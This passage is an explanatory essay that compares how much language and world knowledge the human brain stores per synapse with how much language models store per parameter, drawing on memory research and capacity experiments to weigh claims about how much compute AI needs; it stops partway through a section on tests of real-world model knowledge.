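# Is the human brain inefficient at storing language and world knowledge, and what would that mean for the compute AI needs?

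## The claim and the quantities it compares

A large language model is a computer program that learns to read and write text by training on an enormous collection of writing. Like the brain, which loosely inspired its design, it is a network of simple units joined by connections, and it learns by changing the strength of those connections. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The largest language models of 2023 had perhaps a trillion, yet they could answer questions on far more subjects than any one person can. Some people conclude that the brain stores language and world knowledge inefficiently, and that AI as capable as a person could run on much less computing power than a network with as many connections as the brain would need.

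### Connections in brains and in models

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron receives signals from the senses or from other neurons, and if it gets enough input, it sends a signal of its own. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that neurons "go ping". A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and the stronger it is, the more a signal crossing it does to set off the next neuron.

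An artificial neuron does the same with numbers. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton builds one by hand. He connects six pixels of a grey image, in two columns of three, to a single neuron. He gives the three connections on the left large positive numbers and the three on the right large negative ones. When both columns are equally bright, the inputs cancel and the neuron stays off. When the left column is bright and the right one is dark, the positive inputs outweigh the negative ones and the neuron turns on, so it detects a small piece of vertical edge. The six adjustable numbers are parameters, and comparisons with the brain usually treat a parameter as the counterpart of a synapse.

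Real networks learn their parameters through training instead of having them set by hand. Hinton illustrates this with a network that must tell pictures of birds from other pictures. Its parameters start out random, so it gives a bird a 50 per cent chance of being a bird. One could raise a single parameter slightly and keep the change if it moved that figure to 50.001 per cent and also helped on average over a few hundred other pictures, then repeat this for the next parameter. This would take an absurdly long time, and Hinton describes it only to give a feel for the process. In practice, training uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the error and calculates for all the parameters at once which way each should move.

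A language model is trained to predict the next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word newspaper article is about 1,000 tokens. When the trained model is run, its parameters stay fixed and it produces its answer one token at a time. Some models use only part of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. A developer pays for training once per model and for running the model every time somebody asks a question.

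### Two statements of the puzzle

The best-known version of the claim comes from *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (CBS News, 2023). Hinton said that even the biggest chatbots have only about a trillion connections, while the brain has 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person does. To him, this suggested that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

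Hinton's estimates of how much more a language model knows than a person vary. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports him as saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, with between 500 billion and a trillion connections in the underlying technology. MIT Sloan reports him as saying a thousand times more. Taken literally, a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections means 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Neither estimate comes with a count of facts, and both are best read as an expert's impressions. They also concern only general knowledge. Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton that spring as saying that GPT-4 was far ahead of a person in general knowledge but behind in reasoning.

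The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026) reaches the same puzzle in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay begun in 2024, by comparing the brain with GPT-3. That OpenAI model from 2020 has about 0.1 trillion parameters, a thousandth of the brain's synapse count. Many results in neuroscience also seem to imply that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters, which would make the brain larger still by comparison. Gwern asks what share of a brain's knowledge and ability GPT-3 has. If it is less than a hundred-thousandth, then the brain must contain more than 99,999 other things that would each need an entire GPT-3, and it is hard to say what they are. If it is closer to a thousandth, which Gwern finds more plausible, then human brains seem to be "highly wasteful of parameter-equivalents".

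The two versions rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one need not apply to the other. GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If one synapse were worth one parameter, a GPT-3 with a thousandth of the brain's knowledge would be exactly as efficient as the brain. The waste in Gwern's version therefore comes entirely from counting a synapse as worth more than one parameter. Hinton counts them one for one, and the waste in his version comes from the estimate of how much knowledge the brain and the model each hold.

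Gwern does not conclude that the brain is wasteful either. The essay instead proposes that brains are overparameterised, meaning that they have many more adjustable connections than the learned content requires, and that the surplus helps people generalise from little experience but gives them a poor memory for facts. Gwern calls this proposal "unlikely".

### Units of information and computation

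Both versions use the phrase "knowing more" without giving a unit. The natural unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The result of a fair coin toss is one bit. A stranger's birth month, one of twelve possibilities, is about 3.6 bits. Repetition adds no information, so a phone number written down ten times contains the same information as one written down once. It therefore matters whether a figure refers to stored information, the learned content in a brain or model after all redundancy is removed, or to storage capacity, the most information the brain or model could hold.

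A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 2.5 × 3.1. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. A chip that performs 100 trillion FLOP/s performs 1,000 trillion FLOP in ten seconds. The compute used to train a model is a total, measured in FLOP, while the compute needed to keep a system thinking at human speed is a rate, measured in FLOP/s.

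Estimates in this field differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s is more than enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The median forecast at that time on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times as large, or about three and a half orders of magnitude more. Part of the gap may arise because the two estimates are for different systems. Byrnes has in mind an AI that could do science like John von Neumann, while the Metaculus question set a much lower bar. However, one would expect a less capable system to need less compute, and the Metaculus estimate is the higher one.

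### Four kinds of efficiency

"Efficient" can mean at least four things here. Storage efficiency is how much information is stored per synapse or per parameter. Compute efficiency is how few operations a given mental task takes, and energy efficiency is how few joules it takes. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a lookup table could store the product of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are a million pairs, and the largest product, 998,001, takes 20 bits to write, so the table fills 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The rule for long multiplication gives the same answers and fits in a few thousand bits of program. Since the rule can be used to rebuild the whole table, the table holds no information that the rule lacks. Its storage efficiency is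 therefore very low, with thousands of bits of space for each bit of information. But the table needs less compute, because looking up an answer takes a single step, while long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine small products and a series of additions.

The same example also distinguishes sample efficiency from energy use. A learner who fills in the table by copying worked examples has to see all million of them, but one who already suspects that a single rule produces all the answers may find it after a handful. That prior assumption makes the second learner much more sample-efficient. Energy use depends on the physical machine. A chip and a schoolchild with a pencil may carry out the same nine products but use vastly different amounts of energy.

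Compute efficiency also depends on how directly a machine does the work. Byrnes compares two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them itself, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Software imitations of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, show a similar gap. Rough imitations ran well enough on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to make it keep up on a PC a thousand times as fast as the console. The compute needed to imitate every synapse in software may therefore be a poor guide to the compute needed for the thinking that the synapses support.

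Memory and computation can substitute for each other, within limits. Byrnes quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. This is about the most extreme version of the view that well-designed programs could do the brain's work with far fewer resources. Byrnes doubts that a 286 would be enough. It can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little for the knowledge a person draws on, and it is too slow to compensate by working things out again each time.

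Hinton compares digital models with the brain separately on storage, energy and data. On storage, he credits the models with packing "a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" (parameters) at an October 2023 panel held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM (2023), *CBMM10 Panel*). He considers them less efficient on energy, arguing that such an intelligence uses so much that it could never have evolved and needed people to build it. On data, he calls the two nearly even if the comparison is fair. Earlier comparisons set an MIT undergraduate against a network that knew nothing, and he says the difference on a new task mostly disappears when a large trained model replaces that network. His comparison leaves out the text used to train the model, which is far more than any undergraduate has read.

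### The argument in four premises

The inference from the puzzle to the computing needs of AI has four steps:

1. Language models store more language and world knowledge per connection than brains do.
2. So the brain is inefficient at this work.
3. So much less hardware than a brain could do the same work.
4. So AI needs less compute than brain-based estimates suggest.

Hinton's remarks cover only the start of this list. He infers a better learning algorithm from the first premise. That inference is about how knowledge gets into the connections, and it leaves open how much hardware it takes to do as much thinking as a person.

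Testing the first premise requires estimating, in bits, how much a person and a model have each learned, then dividing each estimate by the number of connections. Byrnes puts the learned content of a whole brain at no more than about 100 billion bits, or one bit per thousand synapses. The comparison is fair only if both estimates count the same kind of content. Counting breadth of facts favours the models. Gwern doubts that any living person could match them on a quiz as broad as the usual AI tests, but grants that in 2024 human experts still usually beat the best models within their own narrow field.

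Getting from there to the second premise requires knowing what the brain's other synapses are for. Hinton divides by all 100 trillion, but those include the ones used for sight, balance and hand movement, whereas a chatbot uses its connections mostly for text. Studies of the language network, the areas of the cortex that respond selectively to language, can narrow the count. Even then, a low figure would show only that storage is inefficient. The spare synapses may still serve a purpose if they let a child learn from fewer examples or let the brain run on less power, which theories of learning and measurements of energy use can help assess.

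The third premise moves from storage to hardware in general, and hardware has to do arithmetic as well as store information. As the multiplication table shows, a compact store can be slow to use. A count of the operations that brain and machine each need for the same task would support this premise, as would a working program with hand-coded structure (rules, facts or algorithms written by people) that does the task with less compute than a trained network. Byrnes describes two camps. One expects AI to beat the brain's compute efficiency by a wide margin, because evolution hardly selected for the ability to write software. The other expects AI to lag for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and has only limited sympathy for the first, because he thinks leaving out functions that AI doesn't need, such as smell,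 would probably save about a factor of two. He is more uncertain about how well silicon suits the brain's algorithms.

The fourth premise depends on how people make brain-based estimates. A common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which signals cross them, and then by the FLOP needed to reproduce the effect of one signal. The number of bits stored is not a factor. Synapses that store little information but carry many signals would make the estimate too high if those signals are useless. Nearly silent synapses add almost nothing to the estimate, and a machine without them would save memory but hardly any computation. Byrnes gets his low figure of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s with this method, using low values for the signal rate and the FLOP per signal, so somebody can accept the fourth premise without accepting the first three. The method estimates the rate of computation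 needed to run a trained system. The total needed to train one also depends on how much data it has to learn from, and evidence on sample efficiency matters more there than any comparison of synapses with parameters.

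## How much knowledge a person stores

Estimates of how much an adult has learned range from about a billion bits to an upper bound of about a trillion. They are based on memory tests, the contents of a language, the speed at which people act, and comparisons with language models.

### Memory tests

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated that a normal adult remembers around a billion bits of information. He borrowed his approach from telephone engineering. As the computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what goes in with what comes out.

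Landauer's data came from experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, on which even a vague memory helps. Often a second group answered the same questions without having seen the material. Subtracting their score removed the answers people could guess and left the amount remembered. Landauer divided this amount by the time spent studying and got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 hours a day for 70 years, that is 3 billion bits, or roughly 370 megabytes. Merkle considers the lifetime estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

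Turning a test score into bits requires an assumption about how the brain codes what it remembers. Landauer assumed that each picture gets a random string of bits. A new picture then seems familiar if its string happens to match one already in memory, which is less likely with longer strings. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Roger Shepard showed people 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then asked them to pick the old picture from pairs of one old and one new. They were right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors came from pairs in which both pictures seemed familiar and people guessed, half of those guesses would be right, so 2 per cent errors means that 4 per cent of the new pictures matched a stored string by accident. For 612 stored strings to produce that many matches, there must be about 15,000 possible strings. That takes 14 bits per picture, or slightly more than 2 bits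 per second of viewing.

Larger experiments give similar figures. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues tested people's memory for thousands of pictures and used Landauer's method to estimate that memory could encode about 14,000 (2<sup>13.8</sup>) different items, which is 13.8 bits per item. Mollica and Piantadosi note in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (2019) that this falls within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item, as does the 10.4 bits that Ferrara and colleagues found in 2017 for children aged four and six.

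Passing the test requires fourteen bits, but a person may remember more about a picture than that. A harder test, with a very similar picture as the alternative, would reveal some of that extra detail. But people's memories of pictures are far from complete. In some experiments, people recognised a picture correctly but often failed to notice that it had been flipped left to right.

### The contents of a language

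Language is one area of knowledge that researchers can itemise. For each part of English, Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start and how uncertain an adult still is, and measured the difference in bits. They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms.

| Part of the language | How they counted it | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds, 15 bits each | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
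| Sounds that make up each word | 40,000 words, 10 bits each | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 40,000 words, 300 bits each | 12 million | 554,000 to 40 million |
| Word frequency | 40,000 words, 2 bits each | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | 111 example sentences | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | | 12.5 million | 0.8 to 41 million |

The total is about 1.5 megabytes, and word meanings make up 96 per cent of it. Grammar takes little because there are few ways to group the words of a sentence. A three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, so choosing the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, which takes 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up these bits for 111 sentences that linguists had chosen to cover the range of English constructions. To estimate what people know about word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two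 words was more common. The participants were right 76.6 per cent of the time, about as often as someone who sorts all words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

Word meanings are much harder to count. Mollica and Piantadosi pictured them as small regions in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Somebody who doesn't know the word "accordion" has the whole space to choose from, while somebody who knows it has narrowed the meaning down to a small region, perhaps without being sure whether a concertina counts. If the whole space has width R, the region has width r and there are N dimensions, the information learned is:

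N/2 × log<sub>2</sub>(R/r) bits

Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. Earlier research had put the number of dimensions at 100 to 500. The central estimate uses 1 bit per dimension and 300 dimensions. The low end of the range is based on the assumption that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with each concept, which takes about 14 bits per word.

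Nearly all of the total therefore depends on two rough choices. *How much information is in a language?*, a commentary on the paper, welcomes the attempt but calls its assumptions "so unconvincing". But even the highest values Mollica and Piantadosi considered plausible give only 5 megabytes.

The omissions from the estimate of 12.5 million bits may matter more. It doesn't count tone of voice, how context changes what a speaker means, or which words are likely to follow which, and the last of these is what a language model learns in training. It also covers only language, so it includes knowing what an accordion is but not who invented it. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is 80 times as large, which leaves plenty of room for such facts. The two estimates are also compatible as rates. Learning 12.5 million bits in 18 years takes 1,900 bits a day, which a person who retains 2 bits per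 second could learn in 16 minutes.

### Ten bits per second

Another way to estimate how much a person stores is to start from how fast a person can take in information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

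Memory contests give similar rates without any typing. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2<sup>226</sup> different orders, and the 2018 world record holder memorised the order of a pack after looking at it for 12.74 seconds, which is 18 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or 5 bits per second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and so is object recognition, at 30 to 50. All these rates are tiny compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses gather.

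A rate of 10 bits per second limits how much a person could learn through deliberate attention. Somebody who took in 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day and forgot nothing would have 15 billion bits, or 1.8 gigabytes, after 70 years. At 50 bits per second, the highest rate that Zheng and Meister list, the total would be 9 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister respond to the objection that some people have photographic memories. Such people would win memory contests, they argue, but the champions still perform at around 10 bits per second. They found one scientific report of a person who seemed to memorise random dot patterns at 100 bits per second, but no later study supported it. They also consider an artist who drew a detailed cityscape after a helicopter flight. Even if he had remembered 1,000 buildings perfectly, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have learned about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes,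 or 4 bits per second.

Another objection is that people seem to see far more than 10 bits of detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister consider this an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and dinner guests who close their eyes can describe surprisingly little of the table.

People might also absorb information without noticing. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens saw edges across only a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180 degrees. Learning this takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is good evidence that the general statistics of a visual scene contain little information, even when learning them changes a great deal of wiring. It is weaker evidence about particular faces, voices and places, which people also learn without trying and which can't be reduced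 to a few statistics.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the typist's 10 bits per second include only choices that change the result of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. The figure therefore leaves out the fine control of the fingers, although the brain has to store that skill too.

### An estimate based on GPT-3

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes derives his ceiling of 100 billion bits, or about 10 gigabytes, from the size of GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. He guesses that the model could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss of performance, and that it would still contain 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, entomology and so on as any person has. A person would then have about 1 gigabyte of this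 knowledge. Byrnes estimates from brain scans and the effects of brain injuries that it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If the rest of the cortex is equally full, the whole cortex stores 10 gigabytes.

As a cross-check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits per second, day and night, for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. He thinks this rate is, if anything, too high. It is ten times Zheng and Meister's figure and 50 times Landauer's.

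Byrnes's method assumes that a chatbot knows more than a person, so it can't be used to show this. If GPT-3 contained only ten times as much of this knowledge as a person, the same steps would give 100 gigabytes. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the hardware needs of AI, found the hundredfold guess implausible because people are more capable than the model. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is working out how to do unfamiliar things, and that this depends mostly on how they learn and less on stored information. His reply answers Cannell's objection but doesn't independently support the factor of 100.

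Byrnes revised his ceiling in June 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant (a person with an extraordinary ability in one area, often alongside a disability). Peek had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, along with telephone directories. Byrnes estimated that the books would take about 3 gigabytes if stored efficiently as English text, and possibly much more if Peek remembered them less compactly. He concluded that his claim of 10 gigabytes was "pretty shaky" and was more comfortable with a ceiling of 100 gigabytes, or about a trillion bits.

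Peek's books alone don't require a ceiling that high. At one bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister use for English, 9,000 books of a million characters each would take up 1.1 gigabytes. But reading them at 10 bits per second would take 43 years of 16-hour days, so either Peek took in text much faster than Zheng and Meister think people can, or he remembered less of it than the reports suggest. His memory is evidence of how much a brain can hold, but he was very unusual, and Hinton's comparison with chatbots is about what ordinary people know.

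### How much the synapses could hold

All of these are estimates of stored information, not storage capacity, a distinction Byrnes admits his original essay handled carelessly. The most direct evidence on the brain's capacity comes from measuring synapses. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the receiving neuron, and a larger spine means a stronger synapse. The researchers looked for places where the same fibre from one neuron connected twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference between them indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

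They found 17 suitable pairs of spines in three rats, and the two spines in a pair were nearly identical in size, typically varying by about 8 per cent. Across all the synapses, the largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With so little variation, two sizes are distinguishable if one is about 17 per cent larger than the other, and 26 steps of this size cover the whole range. A choice among 26 levels carries log<sub>2</sub>(26), or 4.7, bits of information.

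If human synapses also hold about 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion of them could hold 470 trillion bits, or almost 60 terabytes. Zheng and Meister do nearly the same calculation and call the result "a vast overestimate", because it assumes that every possible combination of synapse strengths would produce a working brain. The brain would also have trouble reading the information out. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting each synapse from what a network of neurons can store and retrieve using its own signals. Individual synapses are unreliable. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would need about 22 minutes of signals, at one per second, to average out the noise to the precision they observed. However, the brain can also store information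 by growing new synapses in particular places, which the 4.7-bit figure doesn't count.

Dividing each total by 100 trillion synapses gives the stored information per synapse:

| Basis of the estimate | Total bits | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, memory tests | 1 billion | 0.00001 |
| Zheng and Meister, 10 bits per second for 70 years with no forgetting | 15 billion | 0.00015 |
| Byrnes, original ceiling | 100 billion | 0.001 |
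| Byrnes, revised ceiling | 1 trillion | 0.01 |
| Bartol and colleagues, capacity | 470 trillion | 4.7 |

The estimates of stored information differ by a factor of 1,000, but even the highest is only about a five-hundredth of the capacity. Landauer noticed the same gap in 1986 and speculated that the surplus capacity lets people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

### Skills and hidden memories

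Memory tests leave out much of what people learn. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how many bits it takes to learn to ride a bicycle. Nor did he measure what it takes to recognise a friend's walk or judge whether bread dough is ready. People can't put such knowledge into words, so a quiz would miss it. It can also last for decades. One psychologist practised searching for targets among unfamiliar objects for about 70 sessions, and 22 years later he was still much faster with those objects than with new ones.

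Including skills could plausibly multiply Landauer's total several times over. Byrnes argues that skills can't take up hundreds of gigabytes. AI models already recognise speech, produce it, analyse images and control robots at least decently, and he believes that each of these models would fit in less than a gigabyte. Ten skills at a gigabyte each would add 80 billion bits, which is 80 times Landauer's estimate but still less than 0.001 bits per synapse. The argument is weaker for skills at which people clearly outperform the models, since a better model might need to be larger.

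People may also retain memories that they can't recall on the day of a test. Multiple-choice questions can detect some of these, but not memories too faint to affect any answer. For hidden memories to bring the total up to even one bit per synapse, a person would have to store more than 100,000 bits every second, day and night, for 25 years. The senses supply enough information for this, so the amount of input alone doesn't rule it out. But details that never affect what a person says or does wouldn't help on a general knowledge quiz, and chatbots seem to know more than people because of how they perform on such questions.

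## How much knowledge a language model stores

Under good training conditions, a language model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Estimates for people range from 0.00001 to 0.01 bits per synapse, which is 200 to 200,000 times less. The figure for models is much better measured, because researchers can choose all of a model's training data and then look up the probability it assigns to each possible answer.

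Those probabilities can be converted into bits of knowledge. Suppose a training text mentions which of 300 universities a woman attended. A model that has read nothing about her gives each university a probability of 1 in 300, so it needs log<sub>2</sub>(300), or 8.2, more bits to identify the right one. If it gives the right university a probability of one half after training, it needs only 1 more bit, so it has learned 7.2 bits. Adding up these gains over every fact in the training text and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's storage efficiency.

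### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this method to biographies of invented people. A program randomly chose each person's birth date from 67,200 options, birth city from 200, university from 300, subject from 100, employer from 263 and pronoun from 2. These facts amount to 47.6 bits per person. For a set of 10 million people, with names picked from 160 million possibilities, each name adds about 4 bits, which brings the total to about 516 million bits. Because the facts are random, a model can't infer one from another and has to store them all.

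The program wrote each fact as an English sentence, using a template picked from 50 for that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, mostly in different wordings. The best models stored 2 bits per parameter whatever their shape, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts about the 10 million people fit into about 258 million parameters. Newer designs such as LLaMA and Mistral stored nearly the same amount per parameter.

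A model might recite a biography without being able to use its facts. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the models extra training on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer questions on most of what they could recite. Only models filled to capacity did noticeably worse, losing about a sixth of their accuracy. Answering questions required training on varied wordings of each biography. When each biography had only one wording, models memorised almost as much but could answer hardly any questions about the people.

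At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. This happens to be close to the 15 billion bits that Zheng and Meister's rate would allow a person in a lifetime. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but they didn't measure that knowledge. They put the combined length at 20.5 billion words, so they are assuming an average of less than 0.7 bits of distinct knowledge per word.

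### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that language models could memorise about 3.6 bits of random text per parameter. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. Each string consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The models memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total stopped rising once it reached the limit. For example, a model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings.

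The limit is higher than for biographies, probably in part because the task is easier. A model that learns biographies must also learn how English sentences work and recognise the same fact in different wordings, which the count of facts leaves out. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran another test, using random labels and a method based on that of Morris and colleagues, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model, and found at least 2 bits per parameter in one case. All these figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might fit in more. For facts that a model can use, 2 bits per parameter remains the most relevant figure.

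When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until they had no room for more. With more text than that, they increasingly relied on patterns in the text that also helped them predict pages they hadn't been trained on. Large models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give an example of a model that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it can't be a copy of its training text.

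A more recent experiment seems to show that a model's storage capacity grows much faster than its size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained single-layer models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest model that could memorise a whole set. They measured size by width, the number of values the model uses to represent a token. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could memorise many more. They conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier experiments suggest.

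However, width doesn't reflect the total number of parameters. The models also had a table with a separate row of parameters for every entity and relation, and this table grew with the number of facts. The other parameters grew too slowly to hold a large set of facts by themselves, since each can store only a fixed number of bits, so most of the information must be in the table. With the table included, the number of parameters grows at about the same rate as the number of bits to be learned, which is compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter.

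### Rare facts, junk and rounding

The figure of 2 bits requires clean data and a great deal of repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li also measured what happens under worse conditions:

| Condition | Bits of useful fact per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| 1,000 times, with seven-eighths of the text junk | 0.8 |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths of the text junk | 0.05 |
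| The same, with a marker on the useful text | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once in training. The model learned almost nothing about them, but training on them interfered with learning the useful facts. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Much of the damage also disappeared when every useful passage began with a special token, just as a web page might begin with the name of its site. The model learned from training alone that the token marked text worth storing.

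Developers often round a model's parameters to save memory (quantisation). Each parameter usually takes up 16 bits during training, and the table shows that rounding to 8 bits loses no facts. Rounding further can lose facts, and common measures of quality may not show the loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography experiment with models whose main parameters could take only three values during training. A model with 2.5 million parameters stored 36 per cent of what an ordinary model of the same size did, and one with 50 million stored just 6 per cent. Between 2.5 million and 25 million parameters, this share fell by three-quarters, while the usual measure of prediction error hardly got worse.

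Three-valued parameters can hold more than this. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that the larger models learned many of the facts and then lost them late in training. Changing how quickly the parameters adjusted in the final stages of training more than quadrupled what the 50-million-parameter model retained. The low figure therefore partly reflects unstable training, and other measurements of storage efficiency may also depend on how a network was trained as well as on its type.

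How much a model can store depends on all its parameters, including those it isn't using. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. With 32 experts per layer, a model used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model with the same total. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports something similar for two such models, which retained knowledge of rare words' meanings after severe rounding better than their active parameters alone would suggest. Other small models kept writing rare words they could no longer define. A model can therefore store many facts while using little compute per token, because that compute depends on the active parameters.

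### The gap per connection

The size of the gap depends on which figure one uses for each side. This table divides three of the figures for models by the four estimates for people:

| Model's bits per parameter | Landauer (0.00001 per synapse) | Zheng and Meister (0.00015) | Byrnes, original ceiling (0.001) | Byrnes, revised ceiling (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ideal training) | 200,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
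| 1 (rarer facts) | 100,000 | 6,700 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 (rarer facts amid unmarked junk) | 5,000 | 330 | 50 | 5 |

The uncertainty about people accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the training conditions for another factor of 40. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for a commercial model, since developers filter their data and many facts appear far more than 100 times. But the top row is too optimistic, because much of what a real model reads is rare or worthless. Nobody has counted all the facts in a commercial model, so we don't know where it falls in this range.

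Byrnes's ceilings may also be too high. His figure of 100 gigabytes for a compressed GPT-3 equals 4.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold only 44 gigabytes. Under his other assumptions, the whole cortex would then store 4.4 gigabytes instead of 10, and the gap would be more than twice as large as under his original ceiling.

The comparison also sets the most a model can store against what a person has stored. A fairer comparison would use the share of available space that each fills. A 16-bit parameter that holds 2 bits of fact uses an eighth of its space. Even at Byrnes's revised ceiling, a person's knowledge would fill only about a five-hundredth of the 4.7 bits that each synapse may have room for. So the brain scores low because people fill little of its space, not because synapses lack room.

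### Tests on real facts

Experiments with invented facts show how much a model could know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead tested the actual knowledge of 201 models by asking them up to 1,400 questions that they had to answer from memory. The questions cover 16 subject areas and seven levels of difficulty, from common knowledge to details such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, assigned the levels by putting the questions to six increasingly capable models. The seventh level contains questions that none of the six could answer.

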